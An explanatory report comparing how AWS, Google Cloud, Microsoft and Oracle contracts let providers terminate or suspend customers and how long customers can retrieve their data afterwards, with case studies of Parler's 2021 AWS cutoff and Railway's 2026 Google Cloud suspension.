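A small website could probably move in 30 days, but a hospital group that has built its patient records on AWS's own database products would have to rewrite software as well as copy data, and would be very unlikely to finish in that time.

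Google Cloud also gives 30 days' notice and may end either the whole agreement or a single order form. Section 8.5 limits this power to the cloud platform and its technical support, so a company that also uses Workspace keeps its email and documents when Google ends the platform contract for convenience. On Workspace's monthly plan, though, either side can decline to renew on 15 days' notice. ConductAtlas's comparison of versions shows no change to section 8.5 in the September 2026 revision, and a clause captured that month still cites the section by the same number (ConductAtlas, 2026).

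Under the Microsoft Customer Agreement, Microsoft must give 60 days' notice of termination, and customers keep their subscriptions and access to online services for the rest of the current term. A customer that bought a one-year subscription on 1 January and receives notice on 1 March keeps it until 31 December.

Azure servers that Microsoft bills by usage get almost no such extension, because their subscription term is normally the billing period. If that period is the calendar month, notice given on 1 March ends the service on 30 April.

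The clause is unclear about subscriptions that renew during the 60 days. If an annual subscription renews on 1 April, the customer can argue that the "then-current" period is the new one, which runs until the following March. Microsoft would answer that the phrase means the period in progress when it gave notice, so it is risky for a customer to rely on the later end date.

The 2019 Online Subscription Agreement lets Microsoft end free and trial offers immediately and without notice, but it has no clause that lets Microsoft end a paid subscription without a reason during its term. For pay-as-you-go customers, that protection lasts only until the next monthly renewal, when newer terms may replace the agreement.

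Oracle has no right to terminate for convenience. Section 9.2 requires it to provide the services for the whole period in the order, so a customer with a three-year order has the firmest promise of supply among the four. Section 2.1 also prevents the customer from cancelling early.

Oracle's promise lasts only until the order ends. In a UK public-sector version of the agreement from May 2024, Oracle must give 90 days' notice if it doesn't want to renew a service that would otherwise renew automatically. The June 2023 text has no such rule, so a commercial customer should ask about renewal well before the end date.

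### Breach, and the time to cure it

All four providers' agreements allow 30 days to cure a material breach. Oracle has to specify the breach in writing, so an email that only mentions unnamed policy violations arguably doesn't start the 30 days. Oracle may extend the period while the customer keeps making reasonable efforts to cure the breach, unless the breach is a failure to pay.

AWS can also avoid the cure period under section 5.2(b)(ii)(A), which lets it terminate immediately if it has a right to suspend and the underlying problem either can't be remedied or remains 30 days after the suspension. The customer need not be in breach. For example, a restaurant owner might complain that an online review is libellous, while the website's operator believes it is true and leaves it up. AWS could suspend the site on 1 March because the review could make someone liable. If the review was still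 up on 31 March, AWS could end the agreement, even though no court had found it libellous.

These 30 days are harder to use than an ordinary cure period, because the customer may be offline throughout and AWS doesn't promise access to the account for repairs. A company whose hacked server is attacking other websites may need account access to clean the server. The company should ask for limited access in writing on the first day, so that it can later show who caused any delay.

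If the problem can't be remedied, AWS doesn't have to suspend the customer before terminating the agreement. But the clause doesn't leave it to AWS to judge whether a remedy exists, so a court could decide that for itself.

Google's September 2026 exception for incurable breaches gives it more control over whether a customer gets 30 days to fix a breach, because the exception applies when Google "reasonably determines" that the breach can't be fixed. In the wording shown in ConductAtlas's comparison, the exception covers only customers' breaches, so a customer must still give Google 30 days even if Google's breach is obviously incurable.

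Google's judgement covers only whether a cure is possible. The customer must actually be in material breach, so Google can't rely on the exception if it reasonably but mistakenly believes the customer is.

The revised clause doesn't define an incurable breach. If a cure means undoing the harm, almost every past violation is incurable, since a customer can't unsend spam, for example. The 30-day cure period would then protect customers from termination over little except unpaid bills. If a cure means stopping the conduct and preventing a repeat, far fewer breaches are incurable, though publishing Google's confidential information would still be one. Customers should argue for the second meaning, because the first would make the cure period nearly useless.

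Google's revision changed the rule for ending the whole agreement but not the rule for ending a single order form, which still requires 30 days. Google must therefore end the whole agreement if it wants to act at once. Under section 8.7, this also ends all the order forms, including those for Workspace, so the customer could lose its email along with its servers.

Microsoft's 2019 Customer Agreement has no exception for incurable breaches. Microsoft may terminate a subscription if the customer hasn't fully dealt with the reason for a suspension within 60 days, twice as long as AWS allows. But it may also terminate after more than two suspensions in any 12 months, even if the customer resolved each one promptly.

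A breach can cost a customer the most at Oracle. If Oracle terminates an order because of the customer's breach, the customer must pay the order's full unpaid balance within 30 days. For example, if a company ordered three years of service for $3 million, payable in equal yearly instalments, and Oracle terminated the order for breach after the first year, the company would owe the remaining $2 million and receive no service for it. AWS charges fees up to the termination date and for any use afterwards. Microsoft makes unpaid invoices due immediately and bills for usage up to termination.

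Google Cloud can also end service to an inactive project even if the customer hasn't breached the agreement. The project must have incurred no fees for 60 days, and during that time either the customer hasn't opened the administration console or the project has had no network activity. Google must give 30 days' notice. A company with a small archive in a forgotten project could lose it if nobody reads the notice.

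### A government request is not an order

AWS may terminate immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". Including requests gives AWS much more freedom to terminate than a clause limited to legal orders would.

Under section 5.2(b)(ii)(C), AWS may end the contract to comply with an official's request, even one it is free to refuse. A court or official issues an order under a legal power, the recipient faces a penalty for ignoring it, and there is usually some way to challenge it. An official can make a request by telephone, without any legal power over the matter. If AWS ends the contract to comply with a request, the customer has no order to appeal against and may not even learn of the request, because the clause doesn't require AWS to disclose it.

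The rule on disclosing customers' data is stricter than the rule on cutting customers off, for which a government request is enough. Under section 1.4, AWS may disclose a customer's content to a government only as necessary to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body". It must tell the customer about the legal requirement unless doing so would be unlawful.

A customer could argue that "requests" means formal, lawful requests, because the word appears beside "the law". Section 1.4 weakens this argument because AWS wrote "binding order" there when it meant one. Section 5.2 also doesn't limit which governments may ask, and a town council and a foreign ministry both seem to be governmental entities. Nor does it give an AI developer more protection than a shop. Still, AWS can use this ground only to comply with an actual request, not merely because it expects official disapproval.

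AWS could also satisfy a request by ending the agreement for convenience 30 days later. If it instead terminates on the ground of the request, the customer loses those 30 days and the data retrieval period that follows a termination for convenience.

Google Cloud's agreement has no clause allowing termination simply to comply with a government request. Section 8.6 allows immediate termination if Google reasonably believes that continuing to provide a service the customer uses would violate the law, or that the customer has violated bribery or export laws or caused Google to violate them. A binding order would normally meet the first condition, because Google would break the law by ignoring it. A ministry's non-binding request would not, so Google would have to give 30 days' notice under section 8.5. However, section 8.6 allows Google to end the whole agreement over a legal problem with one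 service.

Microsoft's clause on legal compliance deals with conditions in a country rather than the conduct of a customer. Microsoft may end a subscription wherever a current or future government requirement does any of the following:

- subjects Microsoft to rules that don't generally apply to businesses there;
- makes it a hardship to keep offering the product without modification;
- causes Microsoft to believe that the agreement or the product "may conflict" with the requirement.

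A law that forces cloud providers to store data locally could qualify under this clause, even if Microsoft could comply at some expense. The clause has no notice period, and the customer's only remedy is a refund of fees prepaid for the period after termination. A request that Microsoft may freely refuse isn't a requirement, so the clause wouldn't help an official who simply wants one company removed. Microsoft's separate trade-law ground could apply to a single customer, but only where export or sanctions law is involved.

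Oracle treats government restrictions as force majeure, meaning events outside a party's control that excuse it from performing. Its examples in section 14 include embargoes, economic sanctions and the cancellation of an export licence. Oracle isn't responsible if such an event prevents it from performing, so service can stop well before the contract ends. If the event lasts more than 30 days, either side may cancel the affected orders in writing. Both sides must make reasonable efforts to limit the effects, which gives the customer an argument if Oracle gives up too quickly.

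### When a supplier leaves

Cloud providers depend on other companies' technology, and AWS passes some of the resulting risk on to its customers. AWS may terminate the agreement immediately if its relationship with a supplier of software or other technology for the services ends, or requires AWS to change how it provides that technology.

Read literally, the clause applies even to customers that don't use the partner's technology. If AWS lost the right to offer one database product, it could end its agreement with a company that had never used that product. The company could argue that the clause only makes sense for customers whose services depend on the partner. That seems right, and AWS would have little commercial reason to insist on the wider reading, but the text doesn't limit the clause this way.

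The other three providers have narrower powers, which mainly concern claims that a service infringes someone's intellectual property. If Google Cloud can't reasonably license, modify or replace the service, it may end the affected part and must refund unused prepaid fees on request. Microsoft may end the affected licence with a refund. Oracle may end the affected services or order on 30 days' notice, and refunds unused prepaid fees. AWS may respond to such a claim by ending the part in dispute or the whole agreement.

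### Withdrawing a service from everyone

Termination ends one customer's contract, whereas discontinuation withdraws a product from every customer while their contracts continue. AWS and Google both promise 12 months' notice of a discontinuation, but this promise does not apply to termination. AWS can end a customer's agreement on 30 days' notice even if it continues to sell the database that customer uses.

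AWS can withdraw a product with less than 12 months' notice if an emergency, a risk of harm to itself or its services, an intellectual property problem or a legal duty requires it. It must still give as much notice as is reasonably practicable. A government request isn't among these exceptions, so AWS needs a stronger legal reason to withdraw a product early than to end one customer's contract.

Google Cloud promises the same 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or makes a major interface change that would break customers' existing software. The promise doesn't cover services that Google hasn't fully released or that it replaces with materially similar ones. Google also keeps the right to make changes that the law requires, that address a material security risk, or that avoid "a substantial economic or material technical burden". The economic exception is the most worrying for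 customers, because heavy losses are an obvious reason to close a product.

In its hosting policies of February 2026, Oracle promises 12 months' notice only "where reasonably practical", and it may require customers to move to a successor service. Customers must also keep their software on versions Oracle supports. If they don't update in time, Oracle may install the update itself or suspend access to the affected service. The general terms of Microsoft's Customer Agreement set no notice period for retiring a product, so an Azure customer would need to check the Product Terms for one.

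### The fastest and slowest routes

Suppose a parcel-tracking company has one-year spending commitments with AWS and Google and a one-year Oracle order, all running from 1 January to 31 December. On Azure, it rents servers that Microsoft bills by usage each calendar month and has a one-year subscription to a software product. On 1 March, each provider sends a notice that takes effect the same day.

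| Provider | Fastest route | Earliest end | Slowest route | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Government request, lost technology partner or irremediable problem | 1 March | Notice without a reason | 31 March |
| Google | Legal ground or incurable breach | 1 March | Notice without a reason | 31 March |
| Microsoft | Government requirement or trade-law risk | 1 March | Notice without a reason | 30 April for the servers, 31 December for the subscription |
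| Oracle | Uncured breach or infringement problem | 31 March | Expiry of the order | 31 December |

AWS can also terminate on 31 March for an uncured breach or an unresolved suspension. A customer on the standard agreement can therefore count on at most a month's warning, however much it spends. The same is true of Google's cloud platform.

Oracle's earliest date is a month later than the others because its breach and infringement clauses both require 30 days. If a new sanction stopped Oracle from providing the service on 1 March, it could cancel the order from 1 April. These are the dates when the contract ends, but the company's website might go offline sooner. Oracle could suspend the service on 1 March if it believed there was a significant security threat, or if the company's digital payment method failed.

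### What a spending commitment secures

The standard terms often bind a customer to spend a large sum without giving it the promise of supply it may expect in return.

A Google Cloud customer can terminate for convenience, subject to the financial commitments in its order form or an addendum, but Google's right to terminate has no such limit. Under section 8.8, Google doesn't have to refund fees after termination unless the agreement expressly provides for a refund or the law requires one. A customer that prepays for a year and receives 30 days' notice in March could therefore lose the rest of its prepayment. If it hasn't prepaid, the order form may determine whether it still owes the unspent part of its commitment. The customer should settle both points in the order form, because it outranks the main agreement.

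When the AWS agreement replaces an older agreement, it preserves earlier commitments to buy services, such as Reserved Instances, which give a customer a discount for committing to server use over a fixed term. AWS can still terminate on 30 days' notice, and section 5 doesn't provide a refund for the unused part of the term. The Service Terms for the product might provide one, and they take precedence over the main agreement.

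Microsoft's fixed-term subscriptions protect the customer better because Microsoft must generally keep supplying them after ending the agreement without a reason. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft also can't raise the price of most committed services during the term. However, the customer loses any committed quantity it doesn't use, and if it cancels a longer Azure subscription after the first 30 days, it must pay for the rest of the term.

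An Oracle order secures a period of service, but Universal Credits don't reserve particular machines. Oracle excludes any service it lacks the capacity to provide in the chosen region when the customer tries to start it. Suppose a company commits $1 million for a year to rent AI chips in Frankfurt, and Oracle has none available there. The company has to spend its credits on something else or in another region, and it forfeits any credits left at the end of the year.

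When the order ends, Oracle moves the account to pay-as-you-go billing unless the customer buys more credits or asks to end the services. Oracle may then change its prices without prior notice.

Oracle also sells Flex Capacity, under which it commits to making a set quantity of a particular resource available at a named location for an agreed period. The customer makes a take-or-pay commitment, meaning it pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. After the period ends, Oracle may reclaim the resources on the notice stated in the offer. It gives this notice through the online console, so the customer needs someone to check the console as the end date approaches.

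## Working out how long data can be retrieved

The retrieval period is the time after a cloud contract ends in which the customer may still copy out its data. The provider usually keeps the data for weeks or months before deleting it, but the retrieval period can be much shorter, or zero.

The table separates the two. It draws on the AWS agreement of June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Microsoft's data protection addendum and section 6.1 of Oracle's Hosting and Delivery Policies.

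| | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to retrieve after the contract ends | 30 days; arguably 90 for personal data | None | 90 days | 30 days |
| Main condition | All bills paid, and AWS did not terminate under section 5.2(b) | Customer must export before the end | Not a free trial | Services have ended |
| Deletion | After 30 days at the earliest, unless AWS terminated under section 5.2(b) | After a recovery period of up to 30 days, then within 180 days | Within a further 90 days | After the 30 days |

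### AWS's 30 days

Under section 5.3(b) of the AWS agreement, AWS won't remove a customer's content as a result of termination during the 30 days that follow it. AWS will let the customer retrieve that content during the same period "only if you have paid all amounts due". A customer with one unpaid invoice, even a disputed one, therefore has no right to retrieve its content, although AWS still can't remove it because of the termination. AWS also charges its normal rates for any use of the services during the 30 days.

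Both promises lapse if AWS terminates under section 5.2(b). This makes some sense for customers who don't pay or who break the rules, but the section also covers government requests and lost technology partners, where the customer may have done nothing wrong. A hospital that has paid every bill could lose its account because AWS's relationship with a software supplier ended, and it would immediately have no contractual right to retrieve its patient records. AWS would probably give the hospital time to retrieve them, but would not be obliged to.

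The exception applies only when AWS terminates. A customer that ends the contract because of AWS's material breach still has its 30 days to retrieve data. If AWS terminates for convenience, the customer has at least 60 days, because the 30 days' notice comes first and the services keep working during it.

Customers can also lose access to their data by closing their account too early. According to AWS's guide to closing an account, closure counts as notice of termination, and it shuts off the services. For the next 90 days, the customer can reach its content only by reopening the account, which means contacting support and paying any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure. This is hard to reconcile with section 5.3(b), which provides for retrieval without mentioning reopening. A customer can avoid this uncertainty by copying all its data before it closes the account.

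### The 90 days in AWS's data processing addendum

The AWS data processing addendum appears to give customers three times as long to retrieve their data. In the copy that AWS (2024) supplied to UK government buyers, AWS agrees to return or delete "Customer Data" at the customer's request until the termination date and for 90 days afterwards. AWS (2025) used the same wording in its December 2025 addendum for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that it runs inside the EU.

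"Customer Data" here means personal data only. A retailer could claim the longer period for its customer records but not for its product photographs or source code. The retailer doesn't need to sign anything, because the AWS Service Terms incorporate the addendum whenever a customer uses the services to process personal data.

It is harder to tell which text prevails. Under section 16, the addendum overrides the main agreement if the two conflict, which seems to favour the customer. But the 90-day promise is "subject to the terms and conditions of the Agreement", so AWS can argue that the conditions of section 5.3(b) apply to it and the two texts do not conflict. The Sovereign Cloud addendum gives this argument some support because it ties retrieval to section 5.3 of the main agreement.

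AWS would have a weaker argument if it claimed that the 30-day limit also applies, because the 90-day period would then have almost no effect. The most sensible reading is that a paid-up customer has 90 days to retrieve personal data if it leaves by choice or AWS terminates for convenience. A customer whose agreement AWS terminates under section 5.2(b) probably has no such right.

European customers can also cite Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires a contract under which the provider returns or deletes personal data, as the customer chooses, once the service ends. The article has no exception for unpaid bills or government requests. It doesn't set a retrieval period, but it would make an outright refusal to return personal data hard for AWS to defend.

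Customers with an old negotiated agreement should check which version of the addendum it contains. The earlier wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts* also gives customers 90 days to retrieve data, unless a government order prohibits retrieval or retrieval "could subject AWS or its Affiliates to liability".

### Google's deadline is the end of the contract

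Google's main agreement ends access to customer data on termination unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Section 9.1 of its data processing addendum lets customers export data "during the Term", and under section 6.2 the customer instructs Google in advance to delete whatever remains when the term ends.

The addendum then refers to "a recovery period of up to 30 days". This does not guarantee the customer any time to retrieve data, because "up to" sets no minimum and the clause gives the customer no right to export anything during the period. Google must then delete the data as soon as reasonably practicable and within 180 days. If the 180 days start after the recovery period, copies could exist for 210 days after the customer lost its right to them. If Google also processes the data under a second, continuing agreement, it keeps the data until that agreement ends.

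In practice, a Google customer has only its notice period to copy its data. That is 30 days if Google terminates for convenience, and no time at all if Google terminates immediately on legal grounds or for an incurable breach. However, the addendum extends the term to any period after termination in which Google continues the services "for transitional purposes". A customer should ask for such a period in writing as soon as it receives notice, although the addendum does not oblige Google to grant one.

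### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft gives customers the longest retrieval period of the four. Under the January 2024 version of its data protection addendum, Microsoft keeps the data in a limited-function account for 90 days after a subscription expires or terminates so that the customer can extract it. Microsoft then deletes the data within another 90 days. The Product Terms exclude certain online services from the addendum, so a customer should check whether it covers every product in which they store data.

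The 2019 Online Subscription Agreement also allows Microsoft to delete a customer's data without any retention period when it ends a subscription over an unresolved suspension. The customer could argue that the addendum's 90 days take precedence, but the data might already be gone.

Oracle's hosting policies allow 30 days to retrieve data, and that period has been stable. Oracle's (2026) list of changes shows that it extended this period to cover pilot services in February 2024 and clarified the use of services at the end of an order that August. None of the five revisions from February 2025 to May 2026 changed the section. Because an expired order for Universal Credits normally moves to pay-as-you-go billing, the 30 days should start only when the services end.

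### Data during a suspension

A suspension doesn't start any of these retrieval periods. Oracle's customers can still access their content during a suspension, but customers of the other three providers have to check the data protection terms for any right to access theirs.

Google's addendum gives customers the best argument for retrieving data during a suspension. Its term includes "any period during which provision of the Services may be suspended", and during the term Google must enable the customer to access and export its data. Since the addendum takes precedence over the main agreement, the customer can argue that Google may stop the customer's servers but must leave a way to get the files out. Google would point out that it promises access only "in a manner consistent with the functionality of the Services", and a suspended service may have no working export function. It could add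 that the definition mentions suspension only to keep Google's privacy and security duties in force. The wording allows both readings, so a customer shouldn't plan its recovery around this argument.

AWS also promises in its addendum to return personal data "at any time up to the Termination Date", a period that includes any suspension. But the customer has to request the data through AWS's controls, and a full suspension blocks access to them.

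AWS's practice with suspended accounts is clearer. According to its help page, updated in March 2026, the customer has 30 days to have the account reinstated. Otherwise AWS closes the account, makes the closure permanent 60 days later and deletes the content. If AWS suspends an account on 1 March, it would close it on 31 March and could delete the files from 30 May. AWS's guide to closing accounts allows 90 days after closure instead of 60, which would move the May date to 29 June, but it is safer to work to 30 May.

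The files still exist during those 90 days, but the customer can't copy them until AWS restores the account. If the problem is an unpaid bill, paying it in full by credit card normally restores service within minutes. If AWS suspects fraud, the customer may have to supply information and wait for a review. If the problem remains after 30 days and AWS terminates the account for that reason, it does so under section 5.2(b), so no retrieval period follows. A customer can therefore go from normal service to permanent deletion without a clear contractual right to copy its files in between.

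AWS's test services, which it labels "beta" or "preview", offer even less protection. Under the Service Terms, AWS may delete content in them after any suspension or termination.

### Whether the EU Data Act helps

Since September 2025, the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has required cloud contracts to allow at least 30 calendar days for data retrieval, "starting after the termination of the transitional period" (Article 25, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX).

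That period comes at the end of a process the customer starts. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes three stages:

1. The customer gives notice that it wants to switch. The contract may require at most two months' notice.
2. A transitional period follows, during which the customer moves to its new provider. It lasts up to 30 days unless one side wants longer.
3. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve anything it left behind.

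A customer that AWS or Google has cut off hasn't started this process, so there is no transitional period for the 30 days to follow. Two other law firms' accounts, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* and Travers Smith's *The Data Act's changes to cloud services contracts*, both describe a contract that ends when the switch is complete or, if the customer prefers to erase its data, when the notice period expires. In both cases the customer has chosen to leave, so the minimum period doesn't seem to apply when a provider terminates on its own initiative.

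A customer given advance notice of termination may still be able to use the Act. If Google gives 30 days' notice, the customer can send a switching notice the same day. The provider must maintain the service during a switch, and the customer can argue that this legal duty overrides the termination date. Google could answer that the Act regulates how customers leave and doesn't remove a provider's right to end a contract. The customer's argument is uncertain, but it has little to lose by sending the notice when the contract is ending anyway.

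After an immediate termination, there is no contract left to switch from. A suspended customer still has its contract, so it can start a switch and claim the 30 days for retrieving data at the end, even if the provider is entitled to keep the customer's servers off in the meantime. A provider that had suspended the customer over stolen or illegal data would no doubt resist this.

AWS's Service Terms incorporate an addendum for customers covered by the Data Act and a similar one for eligible UK accounts. AWS says the UK version lets customers keep using the services during a switch and gives them free credits for transferring their data out. AWS must first confirm that the request qualifies as a switch, so this help also depends on the customer choosing to move.

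### Copying 10 petabytes

The retrieval period is useful only if the customer can finish copying within it. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and a large video archive or a collection of AI training data can run to several. The minimum copying time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection:

- 10 petabytes is 10¹⁶ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁶ bits.
- At 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second, the copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.
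- At 100 gigabits per second, it takes about 9 days.

These figures assume that the connection runs at full speed day and night. If it averages 70 per cent of that speed, the slower copy takes 132 days and the faster one 13.

The next table shows how fast a customer would need to copy 10 petabytes, assuming it starts on the day it receives notice and has paid its bills.

| How the contract ends | Days to copy | Speed needed, gigabits per second |
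|---|---|---|
| AWS or Google terminates immediately | 0 | Impossible |
| Google terminates for convenience | 30 | 31 |
| AWS terminates for convenience | 60 | 15 |
| Oracle terminates for an uncured breach | 60 | 15 |
| Microsoft terminates usage-billed servers for convenience | 150 | 6 |

A customer with a 10-gigabit connection would finish in time only at Microsoft. Even 90 days would be almost three days too short. Regulated firms can often negotiate longer exit periods, but customers on standard terms need either a faster connection or an existing copy elsewhere. The destination also needs 10 petabytes of free storage, which few companies keep ready.

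Some customers can avoid AWS's charges for transferring data out. In March 2024, AWS announced free credits for departing customers, valid for 60 days (SiliconANGLE, 2024), which is about a month less than the slower copy takes. According to the UK competition authority's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*, the credits are for customers moving all their data off AWS or leaving a whole service, and they may not apply to individual workloads. A company that makes a second copy as a precaution while staying with AWS would therefore probably pay the normal rates.

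Shipping disks is an alternative to using the network. Microsoft offers an import and export service for physical storage media, but it accepts no liability for media that are lost, damaged or destroyed. At 20 terabytes a disk, 10 petabytes would fill 500 disks, so the customer would want to keep the original data until it had checked them all.

### What copying can't move

Even with all its data, a business can't run until someone rebuilds the settings that connect its databases, servers and users. AWS doesn't promise to hand these settings over. Section 5.3(b) lets a customer retrieve only "Your Content", and AWS's Service Terms exclude access controls, permissions, rules and metadata tags from that definition. Customers can keep their own record of these settings outside the account. They should also keep copies of their encryption keys there wherever the service allows it, because an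 encrypted backup is useless if the only key was in the account that AWS closed.

A company can lose its web address before it loses its data. If it registered its domain through AWS, AWS sends daily warning emails for up to five days after the account closes and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, AWS either deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it to the registrar. The company may never receive the warnings if its email uses the same domain and stopped working when the account closed.

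A customer can't move reserved computing capacity to another provider either, because a reservation applies only to one provider's machines. If a company has reserved 5,000 AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models), its new provider may have none free for months. The company may also have to keep paying for the old capacity. AWS, for example, keeps invoicing customers for Reserved Instances and Savings Plans after they close their accounts, until those commitments expire.

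An AI developer's model is often the easiest thing to save. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under half an hour. Running it elsewhere is harder if the developer built its software for chips that only one provider rents out, such as AWS's Trainium. Frameworks such as PyTorch hide some of the differences between chips, but engineers would still have to rewrite any code they had tuned for Trainium and check that the model gives the same results on the new hardware.

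## When providers used these powers and what customers could recover

The suspension clauses were tested when AWS took the social network Parler offline in January 2021. Parler didn't deny that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules, and a federal court refused to order AWS to restore its service. In May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, and restored its access within minutes. Railway says Google suspended it by mistake, which raises the question of what a customer can recover when the provider is wrong.

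### Parler's claim to 30 days

Parler started in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter, and AWS hosted it from June of that year. By January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts. It moderated most posts only after someone complained about them, and it wrote in its published guidelines that it preferred to keep removals to a minimum.

The main record of the dispute between AWS and Parler is the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. AWS's acceptable-use policy at the time banned content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable", and Parler had agreed to ensure that its users' posts complied. AWS told the court that it had repeatedly raised violent posts with Parler in the preceding weeks without getting an adequate response. But in its *Complaint* (2021) from a later lawsuit, Parler alleged that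 AWS had raised no major concern in two years and had told Parler that it was "okay" two days before announcing the cutoff.

On 6 January, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Many new users joined Parler over the next few days, and it built up a backlog of about 26,000 posts that, it later acknowledged, potentially encouraged violence. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler to say that it had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and that AWS would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. Clearing the backlog in 24 hours would have meant reviewing about 18 posts a minute. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January.

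AWS argued in court that Parler had broken the contract by hosting calls for violence and failing to remove them in time. Fortune (2021) reported that two Amazon executives said Parler's users had threatened Amazon's drivers, buildings and managers. AWS called the suspension a "last resort", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*.

Parler's contract claim rested on section 7.2(b)(i) of its agreement, which let either side terminate for a material breach that remained uncured 30 days after notice. Parler had received little more than a day. The court rejected the claim by reading the clauses around it:

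1. Section 7.2(b)(ii), the next provision, let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend under section 6.
2. Section 6 let AWS suspend immediately if it determined that the customer was in breach of the agreement.
3. Parler didn't deny that it was in breach, so AWS could suspend or terminate at once.

AWS maintained that it had only suspended the account, not terminated it. The court thought the difference did not matter at that stage, because the contract allowed suspension and termination in the same circumstances.

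The ruling has limited weight as precedent because the judge decided only whether Parler was likely to win. She ruled ten days after Parler sued, before either side had to hand over documents. Parler hadn't disputed the violations or answered AWS's reliance on section 7.2(b)(ii). A customer that denies the breach and can produce evidence would be in a different position.

### How the same clauses read now

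AWS has since narrowed its power to terminate, but a site like Parler could still go offline just as quickly.

| | Agreement in the Parler case | AWS agreement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach that allows suspension | Any breach | Material breach, though other grounds need less |
| Warning before suspension | None | None |
| Termination on a suspension ground | Immediately | Immediately if the problem can't be remedied; otherwise after 30 days of suspension |
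| Where an American customer brings a dispute | Parler sued in federal court | Arbitration, with few exceptions |

A backlog of 26,000 posts would probably amount to a material breach. Even if it didn't, section 4.1(a) would allow suspension because AWS could reasonably determine that calls for violence "could" expose someone to liability.

AWS would find it harder to justify termination on the same day. Parler said it was testing a system to catch violent posts before they appeared, so it could argue that the problem was fixable and that AWS had to wait 30 days. AWS would reply that Parler "cannot comply", as it wrote in its email, and so the problem could not be fixed. If Parler won that argument, its contract would have continued into February, but its website would have been offline the whole time.

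The July 2021 version of the acceptable use policy no longer relies on wording as loose as "otherwise objectionable", but it forbids encouraging violence, which was the complaint against Parler.

Google's standard terms give a customer in Parler's position 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy, about as long as AWS gave Parler. Google can often skip this period by using its power to suspend immediately.

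### Why the court refused an injunction

A preliminary injunction is a court order that lasts until the trial. To get one, Parler had to show that it was likely to win, that it was likely to suffer harm that damages couldn't repair, that fairness between the parties favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states also allow an injunction if the customer raises "serious questions" about the merits, would suffer much more without the injunction than the provider would with it, and meets the harm and public-interest tests.

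Parler claimed that AWS had breached their contract, conspired with Twitter, and interfered with Parler's business. All three claims failed on the merits. Parler produced no evidence of an agreement between AWS and Twitter, and its complaint that AWS treated Twitter more leniently failed because AWS wasn't yet hosting Twitter's feed.

The harm to Parler was serious, and the judge accepted that it might be irreparable. A threat to a company's survival can count as irreparable harm. But Parler had admitted that damages could compensate it for much of the harm, which substantially weakened its case.

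Public safety also weighed heavily against Parler, because restoring the service before Parler had better moderation would have put the violent posts back online two weeks after the riot. A company suspended over a false fraud alert wouldn't face that objection and would have a stronger contract claim, so Parler's defeat is weak evidence of how such a company would fare.

Parler made a procedural mistake that other customers can avoid. It asked for an emergency order without certifying that it had tried to notify AWS, so the court made it give notice first. The process took ten days, a long time for a business that earns its money online. AWS answered on 12 January, and the court held a hearing on the 14th and ruled on the 21st.

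### What happened to the lawsuit

Parler came back online in mid-February on servers run by SkySilk, a Los Angeles company, MyNorthwest reported. On 2 March it dropped the federal suit "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, according to Law Street Media. It then sued in a Washington State court for money instead of restored hosting. It again argued that AWS owed it 30 days' notice, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*.

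Amazon moved the new case to federal court and accused Parler of seeking a friendlier judge, according to Government Technology's *Conservative Social Media Platform Moves to Sue Amazon*. After months of argument over where the case belonged, the federal judge sent it back to the county court, The Chronicle reported. The case was still pending in February 2022, when Parler (2022) announced a subpoena for Twitter's documents. No court seems to have published a later ruling on the 30-day claim, and the final outcome is unclear.

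### Railway's eight hours

Railway runs developers' code so that they don't have to manage servers themselves. About three million people use it. Sharwood (2026), in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, put Railway's spending with Google at eight figures a year. The Stack put it at about $2 million a month, or $24 million a year.

Railway published its own timeline in *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). The times below are in UTC and start on the evening of 19 May 2026.

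| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring raises the first alert |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files a top-priority ticket with Google |
| 22:29 | Railway regains access to the account, but its servers and disks are still down |
| 22:35 | Railway's services on AWS and its own hardware start to fail |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready |
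| 01:38 | The network carries traffic again |
| 04:00 | The dashboard and programming interface work |
| 06:14 | Railway stops repairs and monitors the system |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident |

The report puts the suspension at 22:20, which can't be right if engineers had identified it a minute earlier. The alerts suggest it began by about 22:10. It is also unclear how quickly Google reacted. A Railway engineer told Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage, but Railway's timeline shows access returning seven minutes after the ticket.

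Restoring the account didn't restart what had been running in it. Disks, servers and networking each had to be recovered separately. Railway then had to release a queue of delayed software updates slowly to avoid overloading its systems. Meanwhile GitHub, where many of Railway's customers keep their code, began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, and this blocked some logins.

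Railway also had servers at AWS and in its own facilities. These kept running throughout, but visitors lost access to them because of one remaining dependency on Google. Railway's "edge proxies", the machines that receive visitors' requests, use a routing table to send each request to the right server. They got that table from software hosted on Google Cloud and kept a temporary copy. When the copies began to expire at 22:35, the proxies could no longer route requests to servers on any cloud.

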